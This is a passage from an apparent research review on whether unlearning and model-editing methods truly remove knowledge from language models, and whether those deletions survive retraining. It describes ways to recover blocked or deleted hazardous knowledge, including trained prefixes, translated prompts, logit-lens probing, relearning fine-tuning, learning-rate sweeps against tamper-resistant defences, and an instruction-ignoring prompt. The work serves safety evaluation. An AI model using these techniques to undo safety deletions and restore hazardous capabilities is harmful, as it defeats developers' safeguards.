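An attacker trying to undo a safety edit has some advantages over someone cleaning a model, who has to find an unknown edit, restore the right answer and keep the model useful. The attacker already knows which question the developer blocked, can try every number of components until an answer appears, and may not care if the model gets worse at everything else. But the experiments cover short facts, and restoring the first token of a name is much easier than recovering long, detailed instructions.

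An attacker may also be able to reverse edits without changing the weights. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained a prefix of 16 vectors on 1,000 edited facts whose original answers they knew. They then put the same prefix before prompts about 1,000 other edited facts. Across three models and five editors, the edited model's top prediction matched the original model's in 80% of cases. On Llama 3 edited with MEMIT, the figure was 84%, compared with 62% for Holmov and colleagues' method of removing selected weights.

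The prefix changes the keys that reach the edited layers, which shrank MEMIT's contribution there by 64% to 87%. This can't fully explain the recovery, because the reduction was similar for facts that the prefix failed to restore. The prefix also worked when it was trained on edits from one editor and tested on edits from another, with matches of 74% to 83%, so an attacker wouldn't need to know which editor the developer had used.

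A version made of ordinary text restored 49% of the original answers. Finding that text requires access to the model's weights, but anyone can then paste it into a chat window. Keeping the edited weights private therefore protects an edit only if nobody can use a copy of them to find the text.

Editors that leave fainter traces don't resolve the conflict, because they protect attackers' edits as well as developers'. AlphaEdit, for example, makes both harder to read from the weights or remove cleanly.

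## Is knowledge that an edit deleted still in the model?

Deleted knowledge is usually still in the model, at least in part. Researchers have recovered "deleted" answers by rewording the question, by reading the model's intermediate layers and by retraining the model on other facts. Retraining recovers the most, and it can recover answers even when prompts recover almost nothing.

Most of this evidence concerns unlearning methods. For model edits, there is one direct study of intermediate layers, and the reversal experiments also suggest that the original knowledge remains. Deleting the strongest components of a ROME-edited matrix usually restored the original answer. Since this deletion adds no information about the fact, the remaining weights must have still supported that answer after the edit.

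### What removal means

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by what would have happened if the fact had been different. For example, the World Health Organization began in 1948, but if it had begun in 1949, the model would have learned 1949. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the weights after unlearning would have been the same in both cases, apart from random variation in training.

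In symbols, Y is the right answer, θ stands for the weights after the original training, and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning. The fact is gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. With two equally likely answers, it ranges from 0 bits, when someone with the weights can do no better than toss a coin, to 1 bit, when the weights settle the question. The definition only suits answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

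A wrong answer doesn't meet this standard. If a model always picks the wrong year out of two, anyone who notices the pattern can work out the right one. A refusal doesn't meet it either, because it shows only what the model does on that prompt.

The Apple edit in the two-dimensional example fails too, because the second column of the edited matrix still supports Microsoft. If Nokia had developed Windows Mobile, that column would presumably support Nokia instead, so anyone who can read the matrix can tell which company the edit replaced.

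Nobody can compute the mutual information for a real model, because that would mean repeating its training many times with different facts. Researchers instead try to recover the answers. If they do much better than guessing, the information was still there, but a failure doesn't show that it is gone, because they may have used the wrong method.

### Prompts

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) used RMU and LLMU to unlearn biology and cybersecurity in two chat models, Llama 3 8B and Zephyr 7B. LLMU is a form of gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's output on other text. Doshi and Stickland first tried to recover the knowledge with prompts alone, by translating the test questions, replacing technical terms with everyday words, or putting five solved questions on another subject before them.

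The score rose more than tenfold in two cases, both of which were translations and involved Llama after LLMU. Guessing would score 25%. The share of questions answered is calculated from the other two columns.

| Questions | Correct (%) | Answered (%) | Correct among those answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, in English | 3.0 | 5 | 59.4 |
| Biology, in Hindi | 37.4 | 77 | 48.6 |
| Cybersecurity, in English | 1.0 | 2 | 51.4 |
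| Cybersecurity, in Farsi | 17.8 | 38 | 46.8 |

The scores rose because the model answered far more questions, not because its answers were more accurate. Even before translation, more than half of the answers it gave were right. LLMU had mostly stopped the model from giving a usable answer. The English figures are based on few questions, and the model may have answered the easier ones, but its accuracy in Hindi is hard to explain unless it still had knowledge of the subject.

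Solved examples also restored some of the lost performance. After Llama had unlearned a broad set of Wikipedia articles on biology, showing it five solved college chemistry questions raised its biology score from 11.7% to 39.6%, compared with 69.6% before unlearning. The chemistry questions can't have taught it much biology.

Prompting recovered much less knowledge after RMU. On the hazardous biology questions, the best prompt raised Zephyr's score from 14.6% to 29.3%, and only 32.1% of the answers it gave were right. These are the best results from many prompts, so some of the gain is luck. Retraining later showed that RMU hadn't removed most of the knowledge, although someone who tested only with prompts might have concluded that it had.

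### Intermediate layers

An attacker who has the weights can also look inside the model while it processes a question. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, tried this on edited models. They chose 587 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew, each with a one-token answer, and used ROME to make the model output the word "dummy" instead. They then used the logit lens to see which words scored highest at each intermediate layer.

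They allowed 20 guesses per fact. Someone breaking into an account may get several attempts at the password, and a person who wants their phone number deleted would hardly be satisfied if it still appeared in a list of 20 guesses.

One attack collected the most probable words at several layers. Another collected the words whose probability rose or fell most from one layer to the next, since a deleted answer often appears in the middle layers and then disappears before the output. This second attack found the deleted answer in 38% of cases with 20 guesses and in 18% with one. A third attack, which needed no access to the weights, sampled the model's answers to automatically generated rewordings of the question and succeeded in 29% of cases.

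Patil and colleagues then compared six goals for the edit. The table shows how often each attack still found the answer within 20 guesses after ROME edited facts from CounterFact.

| Goal of the edit | Most probable words (%) | Largest changes between layers (%) | Rewordings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output "dummy" | 36.8 | 37.7 | 29.0 |
| Output a false answer | 99.2 | 99.8 | 20.1 |
| Make the original answer improbable | 22.2 | 25.4 | 22.8 |
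| The same, for several rewordings | 56.4 | 60.7 | 29.3 |
| Keep the answer out of the top words in chosen layers | 4.4 | 20.3 | 27.8 |
| Make all words equally probable in chosen layers | 1.7 | 2.4 | 27.9 |

In the second row, which shows the usual kind of edit, the original answer was almost always among the candidates even though the edit worked. But on zsRE facts, the same two attacks succeeded in only 21% and 45% of cases. Some of the CounterFact hits may come from related words, because a layer that ranks "Islam" highly may also rank "Christianity" highly, even if it wasn't the original answer.

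Lucky guesses can inflate all these figures. A list of twenty common languages would contain the right answer to many questions about a person's mother tongue, so a hit doesn't always mean that the model revealed the fact.

Making all words equally probable nearly stopped both attacks on the intermediate layers, but it did nothing against rewordings. It was also much less effective with MEMIT, where the three attacks still succeeded in 34%, 39% and 51% of cases. Among edits with "dummy" as the new answer, the highest attack success rate was 89%, for MEMIT edits to zsRE facts. MEMIT changes several layers, which might leave more traces, but its edits were also weaker.

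Training the edit on several rewordings protected against only those exact rewordings. A more forceful edit made new rewordings less successful at recovering the deleted fact, but it also lowered accuracy on related facts by 27.8 points.

Finding nothing in the intermediate layers is weak evidence of removal, because the weights can contain knowledge that the model doesn't retrieve on a given prompt. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied a relative of RMU that pushes the hidden states for an unwanted topic in a chosen direction. The method was used to make four versions of Zephyr 7B, each with a different direction. With the logit lens, their accuracy on hazardous biology was 26% to 28%, about the same as guessing.

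They then computed the average difference between the hidden states of the unlearned and original models, and removed that direction from the unlearned model. Accuracy rose to between 62.5% and 63.8%, compared with 63.9% before unlearning. An average difference can't contain the answers to more than 1,200 separate questions, so the answers must still have been in the unlearned weights.

### Retraining on other facts

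In a relearning test, researchers briefly train the unlearned model and check whether the deleted knowledge comes back. But if the training data contains the deleted facts, the model may learn them again. Deeb and Roger avoid this by dividing the deleted facts into two groups, retraining the model on one and testing it on the other.

They used sets of 785 multiple-choice questions, mainly with Llama 3 8B. After unlearning all the facts, they retrained the model on 628 of them and tested it on the remaining 157. They repeated this with a second split and averaged the results. The facts in the two groups are independent, so learning the year of one event shouldn't help with the year of another.

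A simple example shows why this can still recover hidden answers. Suppose the right answer to every question leads the alternatives by 2 points, and unlearning applies a shared penalty of 3 points, so each right answer trails by 1. Retraining on the first group can correct those answers by removing the penalty, which also restores the 2-point lead in the second group. If unlearning had reduced every lead to zero, retraining on the first group would leave the second at chance.

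Deeb and Roger checked the test in both directions, using invented birthdays for invented people. They first retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays. Its best score on the test group was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Taking the best of several runs would explain at least part of the difference.

For the opposite check, they built a model in which they knew the knowledge was only hidden. They taught it birthdays by training the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half. The first half didn't change during unlearning, so the birthdays must still have been there. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on one group of them brought accuracy on the other group back to 83%.

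Deeb and Roger's main experiments covered three kinds of knowledge from pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, general knowledge from MMLU, and hazardous topics from WMDP. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences and tested them as multiple-choice questions, so that a method couldn't succeed by suppressing a single format. They counted only models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on other material.

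Their measure is the recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Retraining the original model in the same way is important because practice with the question format can raise any model's score. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method and every kind of pretraining knowledge.

Guessing inflates this figure somewhat. If the original model scored 70% and the unlearned one 62%, the recovery rate would be 89%, but the unlearned model would have regained 82% of the original's advantage over guessing.

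Stronger unlearning didn't reliably stop retraining from restoring deleted knowledge. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining still restored most of the deleted years. Unlearning with no attempt to protect other knowledge often failed too. Methods designed to resist retraining need to be considered separately.

A low recovery rate wouldn't prove that the facts were removed. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on the first group would uncover only that group. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because nobody can divide a skill into independent halves.

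### Facts the model learned late

The invented birthdays gave a different result when Deeb and Roger used them to compare unlearning methods. They taught the model the birthdays by fine-tuning, since no pretraining text contains them. The recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers, but it was still high after RMU. Guessing alone would give about 25% if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, so the first two methods may have removed most of what the model had learned.

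Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively shallow changes, which later training can easily undo. This fits Wen and Zhang's finding that edited facts usually disappear sooner than original ones, but the birthdays are only one dataset.

Because of this difference, good results on invented facts can make an unlearning method look more thorough than it is. Researchers often teach a model invented facts and then delete them, as Khan and Sohel did with fictitious authors, because they then know exactly what the model learned and when. But the dangerous knowledge a developer wants to delete nearly always comes from pretraining, and the same methods did much worse on knowledge learned there.

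### Unrelated training text

Retraining can restore deleted knowledge even when the training text isn't about the deleted topic. Doshi and Stickland trained their unlearned models on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages, for 1,000 steps. This raised Llama's score on hazardous biology after LLMU from 3.0% to 72.7%, slightly above its 71.0% before unlearning. Zephyr had scored only 29.3% after RMU with the best prompt, but retraining raised its score to 65.7%, compared with 66.3% originally. In all 12 comparisons, the final score was within 5 points of the original or above it, and 100 steps were usually enough. The models can't have learned so much specialised biology from so little general text.

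By contrast, Dang and colleagues found that deleted knowledge did not come back when they trained their models on up to 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. But training on a small number of samples from the deleted material, or from closely related material, restored it fully.

The choice of text may explain the contrast. During unlearning, Dang and colleagues trained the model to keep its hidden states the same on other passages from the Wikipedia collection they later used for retraining. The model already handled such text normally, so training on more of it created little pressure to undo the deletion. Doshi and Stickland retrained on text from a different source than the text on which they had tried to preserve the model's behavior.

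A weakness of this explanation is that RMU had hardly affected Zephyr's handling of web pages either, yet training on them restored the knowledge. Zephyr's perplexity on web pages, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 7.9 to 8.5 after it unlearned hazardous topics. The two studies also used different unlearning methods and training settings. Retraining the same unlearned model on both collections would help settle the question. Until then, a developer can't assume that a deletion that survived training on one unrelated dataset is safe from ordinary fine-tuning.

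The amount of retraining text matters too. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, used gradient ascent to unlearn arXiv abstracts and GitHub code in Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, across 100 successive requests. The model's accuracy on the deleted text fell from 78.9% to zero. The table shows this accuracy after retraining on different kinds of text, with the amount as a percentage of the deleted text.

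| Amount of retraining text | Deleted text (%) | Text the model should keep (%) | Unrelated text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

A test that stopped at 10% would have suggested that unrelated text was harmless. But in the last column, unrelated text may mainly have repaired the model's general command of language rather than brought back deleted knowledge. Unlearning had broken the model so badly that it predicted nothing correctly. Accuracy here presumably means the share of tokens the model predicts correctly, and a capable model can predict many tokens in an abstract it has never seen. Testing a model trained without the deleted texts would show how much of the 65.7% comes from memory.

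### Four regimes of forgetting

Xu and colleagues classify the outcomes of unlearning by whether the forgetting is catastrophic and whether it is reversible. Forgetting is catastrophic if the model also gets much worse at material it should keep, and reversible if retraining brings its performance on the deleted material almost back to the original level. The table gives an example of each combination in Yi-6B, which originally scored 78.9% on the deleted text and 65.5% on other text. Each cell shows accuracy after unlearning, then after retraining.

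| Regime | Example | Deleted text (%) | Other text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, not catastrophic | RMU, low learning rate | 48.9, then 79.8 | 58.6, then 64.6 |
| Reversible, catastrophic | Gradient ascent, moderate learning rate | 9.1, then 80.0 | 6.2, then 65.0 |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | Gradient ascent, high learning rate | 0.0, then 2.1 | 0.0, then 1.8 |
| Irreversible, not catastrophic | Gradient difference on selected weights | 27.8, then 31.5 | 51.4, then 53.5 |

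The second row is the most misleading in practice, because a model that fails at everything appears to have lost the knowledge for good, and most checks would give the same impression. In another such model, rewordings, a jailbreak prompt, five examples from the deleted text and 4-bit rounding (which can restore knowledge after gentler unlearning) all left accuracy at 0.03% or less, but retraining on the deleted text brought it back to 78.2%.

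However, that retraining used the same texts as the test, so it may have taught the model some of them again. After retraining, several models scored higher on the deleted text than the original model did, up to 83.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by retraining reinforces the features of the text. A simpler explanation is that these models had extra training on it. Giving the original model the same extra training, as Deeb and Roger do, would distinguish between these explanations.

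In the third row, the deleted knowledge may well be gone, but so is the rest of the model's knowledge, so the developer would do better to start again from another model.

Xu and colleagues also tried to tell the regimes apart before any retraining. They measured how far a model's average hidden states had moved along the two directions in which the original model's hidden states vary most. After gradient ascent, models with an average shift of about 10 to 12 recovered, while those with a shift of 133 did not. The measure is less reliable for comparing models across unlearning methods. A model with a shift of 31.7 after gradient ascent recovered to 65.7% when retrained on unrelated text, but the model in the last row barely improved, despite its smaller shift of 26.0.

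Developers want the result in the last row, but Xu and colleagues call it only "seemingly irreversible". They produced it with WAGLE, which finds the weights that most influence the deleted text and changes only those. Qwen3 8B and Llama 3 8B behaved similarly, regaining 5 to 7 points of the 30 to 34 they had lost.

But these tests were less demanding than the others. Xu and colleagues retrained the models only on unrelated text or on text they were meant to keep, whereas in the main experiments retraining on a tenth of the deleted text restored most of the lost accuracy. The deletion also lowered Yi-6B's score on other text by 14 points. A much harder test would be to retrain a model on half of the deleted material and check whether it recovers the other half, with the two halves independent of each other.

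## Can a deletion be made to withstand retraining?

Newer unlearning methods can make deleted knowledge much slower to return, and one combination of methods kept accuracy on that knowledge near guessing level in a demanding test. But most methods that seemed to resist retraining failed when researchers raised the learning rate. More durable results come from models that never learned the material, or from new models trained to imitate an unlearned one. Both take far more computation than an edit.

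### How to test a claim of resistance

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and a poorly chosen rate can make a weak deletion look strong. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on hazardous biology at five learning rates and counted the steps until each model scored above 60% on the WMDP questions.

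| Model | Result at the lowest rate | Fewest steps to pass 60% at any rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | passed 60% in 93 steps | 10 |
| RMU | 55.8% after 510 steps | 23 |
| NPO with SAM | 45.6% after 510 steps | 43 |
| Gradient difference | 44.4% after 510 steps | 50 |
| TAR | 30.7% after 510 steps | 66 |

NPO is a gentler form of gradient ascent, and SAM and TAR are additions meant to make a deletion last. TAR looks almost unbreakable at the lowest learning rate, but at a rate that works better for the attacker, it adds only 56 steps to the number the original model needed. Every earlier method in the comparison passed 60% at some learning rate. An attacker can try several settings and keep the best, so a test should too. *TamperBench* (2026) automates the search over a range of training settings for each attack.

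A test should also vary the type and amount of retraining data, since either can decide whether a deletion holds.

A model can also resist retraining because it is broken or because it never forgot anything. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) measure how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight by averaging the squared gradient of the prediction error over a set of texts. They do this before and after unlearning for hazardous texts, harmless texts from the same field and general text, then sort the unlearned models by how the change is distributed.

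They then retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B with the same budget.

| Change made by unlearning | Number of methods | Accuracy regained (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 3 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Large on the topic, small on general text | 5 | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Large on general text too | 3 | 0.0 to 1.2 |

The RMU model regained 27.4 points. RMU had cut accuracy on the hazardous questions by 48%, or about 29 points if the model started near 60%, so retraining probably restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. The models in the last row regained almost nothing because they had collapsed. After gradient ascent, for example, perplexity on general text was about a thousand times higher. A ranking based only on points regained would list these models, and the three that had forgotten almost nothing, as the most resistant.

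The groups classify particular results, not methods. For example, RMU changed Qwen3 32B so little that Ataee and Triantafillou put that result in the first group. They also caution that their measure shows where a model changed, not whether the knowledge is gone.

A fair comparison therefore needs models that start with similar scores on the deleted material and similar general ability. It also needs a baseline that never saw the material, because any model can learn something from the retraining data. In *UnAct* (2026), a study of image classifiers, a model that had unlearned one class of images recognised 87.3% of them after five retraining steps, compared with 0.0% for a model trained without that class. *UnAct* draws no conclusion from another setting, because retraining badly damaged the baseline there.

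A model that resists all training would also resist relearning, so another useful test is whether the model can still learn something else. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) retrained its unlearned models on the deleted material and, in separate runs, trained them to classify news articles. With its method added, the models regained less of the deleted material and learned the new task better than they did without it.

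### Changing directions that retraining rarely restores

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, argue that deletions are fragile because of the directions in which they change a model's internal vectors. They ran the texts to be deleted through Llama 3.1 8B and found the principal components of its MLP outputs, which are directions ordered by how much the outputs vary along them. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and deletion by gradient ascent made its largest changes along these. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change along the dominant components, but much less along the minor ones.

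Under a simplified, linear model of training, they derive the share of the change that retraining restores along component k:

share restored ≈ 1 − exp(−cσₖ²T)

Here σₖ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If a dominant component has 100 times the variance of a minor one, retraining that restores 99% of the change along the dominant component restores only about 4.5% along the minor one. Many texts share the dominant components, so almost any related example helps to restore them.

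According to this formula, 100 times as many steps would restore 99% of the minor component too. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that the training signals along minor components largely cancel across examples, so an attacker could not reliably rebuild those components even with unlimited training.

The MCU method removes the average direction and the strongest components from the internal vectors before it computes the unlearning loss. This pushes the deletion into the minor components. Its developers combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which makes the MLP outputs perpendicular to the original ones. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from each weight update.

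They used Deeb and Roger's test, retraining each model on 80% of the deleted facts and scoring it on the rest. The table shows the results for cybersecurity, where random guessing would score 25%.

| Method | After unlearning (%) | After retraining (%) | MMLU after unlearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
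| RMU + CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 64.1 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

Adding MCU alone to RMU hardly improves its resistance to retraining. The models with and without MCU started with almost the same score on the deleted material, and retraining brought both back to about 54%. The large improvements come only when MCU is combined with CIR.

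Xiao and colleagues emphasise how much the score rises during retraining, and in the last two rows MCU reduced this rise from 17.0 to 5.7 points. About half of that reduction comes from the different starting scores. Without MCU, the model started at 20.2%, which is below chance, so it had more room to rise. MCU lowered the score after retraining by only 5.6 points.

The best combination still resisted retraining well. On hazardous biology, the original model scored 64.0%, and the unlearned model scored 22.8% before retraining and 26.4% after. Retraining recovered far more after the methods Deeb and Roger tested. The MMLU score fell by less than one point.

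The result depends on careful tuning, though. When the average direction was not treated separately, the biology score after retraining was 35.4%, worse than the 29.7% for MLP Breaking and CIR without MCU. The main results also don't include a model that never learned the material, so the baseline is guessing. Xiao and colleagues add that MCU may need further defences against jailbreaks and quantization.

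In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) train a small classifier to tell toxic text from harmless text by the model's hidden states, while training the model to make the two indistinguishable. They report that this withstands retraining on 10 toxic examples or 1,000 harmless ones better than earlier methods. Their models had at most about 2 billion parameters, and the result may not carry over to facts because toxic language is a behaviour.

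### Changing weights that later training does not use

Training changes a weight only if the training text activates its input. A deletion would therefore survive later training if it were confined to weights whose inputs the new text doesn't activate, but training on text that does activate them could undo it.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, use this idea to predict which deletions will last. They give each weight a score for its importance to the deleted material:

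F = |W| · x_f / x_r

Here |W| is the size of the weight, and x_f and x_r measure how strongly the deleted and retained texts activate its input. Swapping x_f and x_r in F gives R, the weight's importance to retained text. The forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG) is the cosine similarity between F and the squared weight changes, minus the cosine similarity between R and those changes. A high value means unlearning mainly changed weights used for the deleted text.

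Earlier work had proposed that deletions last longer when they move the weights further overall, but random noise also moves the weights far and only wrecks the model. Chen and colleagues compared FRAG with this distance as predictors of how much was regained by 30 unlearned models that had not collapsed. The rank correlation was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. FRAG is less useful for comparing methods that change nearly all the weights, because those methods all score close to zero.

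They also built a deletion method on the same principle, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), which sets to zero the weights that matter most for the deleted material and least for the rest. The table shows results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that had learned facts about fictitious authors. The retraining data included both deleted and retained facts. Extraction strength measures how readily the model reproduces the deleted text.

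| Method | Extraction before retraining | Extraction after | General ability before | General ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the deleted facts | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.596 | 0.597 |
| Gradient difference | 0.123 | 0.441 | 0.498 | 0.600 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.331 | 0.487 | 0.600 |
| Selective pruning | 0.124 | 0.237 | 0.486 | 0.520 |
| FRP | 0.099 | 0.201 | 0.494 | 0.526 |

The comparison is close to fair because the four unlearned models started with similar general ability and had forgotten similar amounts. The FRP model regained the least, though far more than the model that never saw the facts. Retraining fully restored the general ability of the models unlearned with gradient difference and NPO, but left the pruned models well below the baseline. Some of FRP's resistance may therefore come from lasting damage. Teaching the models an unrelated task would help show how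 much.

The model had also learned these facts by fine-tuning, which probably makes them easier to delete. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that vision-language models forget fine-tuned knowledge faster than knowledge from pretraining, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest something similar for language models.

On cybersecurity knowledge from pretraining, FRP lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B from 58.3% to 42.9%, still far above guessing, and accuracy was 41.7% after retraining. RMU lowered accuracy to 47.9%, but retraining brought it back up to 55.2%. However, FRP also lowered the model's MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%, while RMU lowered it by less than one point. Chen and colleagues retrained these models only on text the models were meant to keep, which is the attack that FRP should resist best.

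### Practising against retraining

Developers can also simulate the retraining attack during unlearning. TAR repeatedly makes a temporary copy of the model, retrains the copy on the deleted material, and then adjusts the original model so that such retraining works less well.

*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) suggests why this may help. Ordinary unlearning switches off the parts of the model that hold the knowledge. Gradients then no longer reveal where those parts are, so further unlearning can't reach them. Retraining the copy switches them back on, so unlearning can reach them again.

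In the earlier example, each right answer leads by 2 points and unlearning hides it with a shared penalty of 3. Retraining removes the penalty from the copy and exposes the 2-point lead. The developer can then compute a weight change that reduces this lead and apply it to the real model. If repeating these steps brings the lead to zero, removing the penalty no longer reveals the answer.

The MUDMAN paper reports hundreds of small experiments with other ideas, including some that edited the model directly. Retraining typically undid these deletions immediately. The MUDMAN method combines simulated retraining with limits on which weights may change, and it outperformed TAR while lowering MMLU by at most one point.

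A deletion trained to withstand simulated retraining may still fail when the real retraining differs from the simulation. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) therefore trains the deletion to last when the model learns an unrelated task, such as solving maths problems, rather than simulating retraining on the deleted material. The method is mainly meant to keep developers from undoing a deletion by accident.

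Simulated retraining takes a lot of computation, because every update to the model requires extra training of a copy. SAM needs less and, like the CoRSA editing method, makes the resulting model less sensitive to small weight changes. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that NPO with SAM matches TAR's resistance with far less computation. In Rosati and colleagues' test, however, both methods failed within 70 steps at the attacker's best learning rate.

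### Making the model hard to train

Rosati and colleagues' own method, SpecDef, makes an already unlearned model difficult to train, but doesn't remove any knowledge itself. For example, it might replace a layer that multiplies its input by 1 with two layers that multiply by 10,000 and by 0.0001, which leaves the output the same. But if training then moves the smaller weight by 0.001, the output changes by 10 times the input. As a result, ordinary learning rates wreck the model, and rates low enough to be safe hardly change it.

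In real models, SpecDef enlarges the strongest components of a few weight matrices and adds layers that compensate. With a large enough multiplier, scores on general benchmarks barely changed before retraining, and retraining then ruined the model at every learning rate tested. Rosati and colleagues count this collapse as a success because the attacker ends up with a useless model. In Ataee and Triantafillou's study, by contrast, the collapsed models were useless to the developer as well.

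An attacker who recognises the defence can multiply the two layers back together. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker can make training work again by spreading the enlarged values over extra layers, for example by using four layers that each multiply by 10 instead of one that multiplies by 10,000. The computation this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the model. The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training, so stronger versions of the same idea would not solve the problem.

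### Distilling the model into a new one

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* why it matters whether the student starts from the old weights.

Researchers trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same next-word probabilities as the English-only model on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model still learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to match the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Behaving like a model that never learned Korean therefore doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because the old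 weights can still contain it.

Training a new student works because it learns only what the teacher's outputs show. Lee and colleagues got similar results when the teacher was an unlearned model, so a developer doesn't need a teacher that never saw the material. In some cases, the student resisted retraining almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. But the student inherits the teacher's faults. In a test that deleted multiplication and division, RMU left the teacher worse at addition and subtraction than another method did, and the resulting student was less resistant to retraining.

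Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one only partly. Their method, UNDO, starts the student from

θ = (1 − α)θᵤ + αβN

where θᵤ is the unlearned model's weights and N is random noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and receives a little noise. The student then learns to match the unlearned model again. A larger α makes the deletion more durable but requires more training. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained without the material, using 60% to 80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

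Those figures come from small models and simple skills. On hazardous knowledge in Gemma 2 2B, UNDO slowed relearning but lowered MMLU scores by 4.9 points on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the student too little, on text amounting to 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

*DUET* (2026) trains a student model to imitate a teacher model that has been told in its prompt to withhold certain knowledge. A further prompt to ignore those instructions raised the teacher's score on Harry Potter questions from 4.5 to 37.6, but the student's only from 6.0 to 7.3. This test changes only the prompt, so it doesn't show whether the deletion would survive retraining.

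### Leaving the material out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. They flagged documents using a list of keywords, and in one version of the filter a classifier then checked some of the flagged documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

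The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of related text. O'Brien and colleagues report that this was more than ten times the resistance of methods applied after training. But the models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool. None of the defences they tested stopped an attacker who combined retraining with such a tool.

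Rosati and colleagues got a less favourable result with one of these models, which passed 60% on the biology questions after 126 steps at their highest learning rate. That is about twice as many steps as TAR needed, but far fewer than 10,000. The unfiltered version had scored only about 50%, so the retraining must have taught the filtered model facts the unfiltered one didn't know, or how to answer this kind of question. Differences in the training data and in the target score could therefore explain much of the disagreement.

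Filters also make mistakes and let some of the material through. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) deals with this by steering what a model learns about a topic into a chosen set of weights during pretraining, so that the developer can remove those weights afterwards. When used to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the method kept more of the model's other knowledge than filtering did for the same degree of removal.

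In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) add active suppression to filtering. They removed medical documents from the training data, then took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. To test the result, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how much text this took for models with about 1 billion parameters.

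| Method | Fine-tuning text needed (million tokens) |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 |
| Filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 |

Teaching the model the removed material was 20 times harder with suppression than with filtering alone, compared with 3 times harder in models a ninth of the size. The model's general ability hardly suffered, though it did somewhat worse on biology.

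Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining text. Filtering also looks much weaker here than in O'Brien and colleagues' study, perhaps because a model can quickly improve at predicting medical papers by learning their style. On medical questions, the advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

### Delay or removal?

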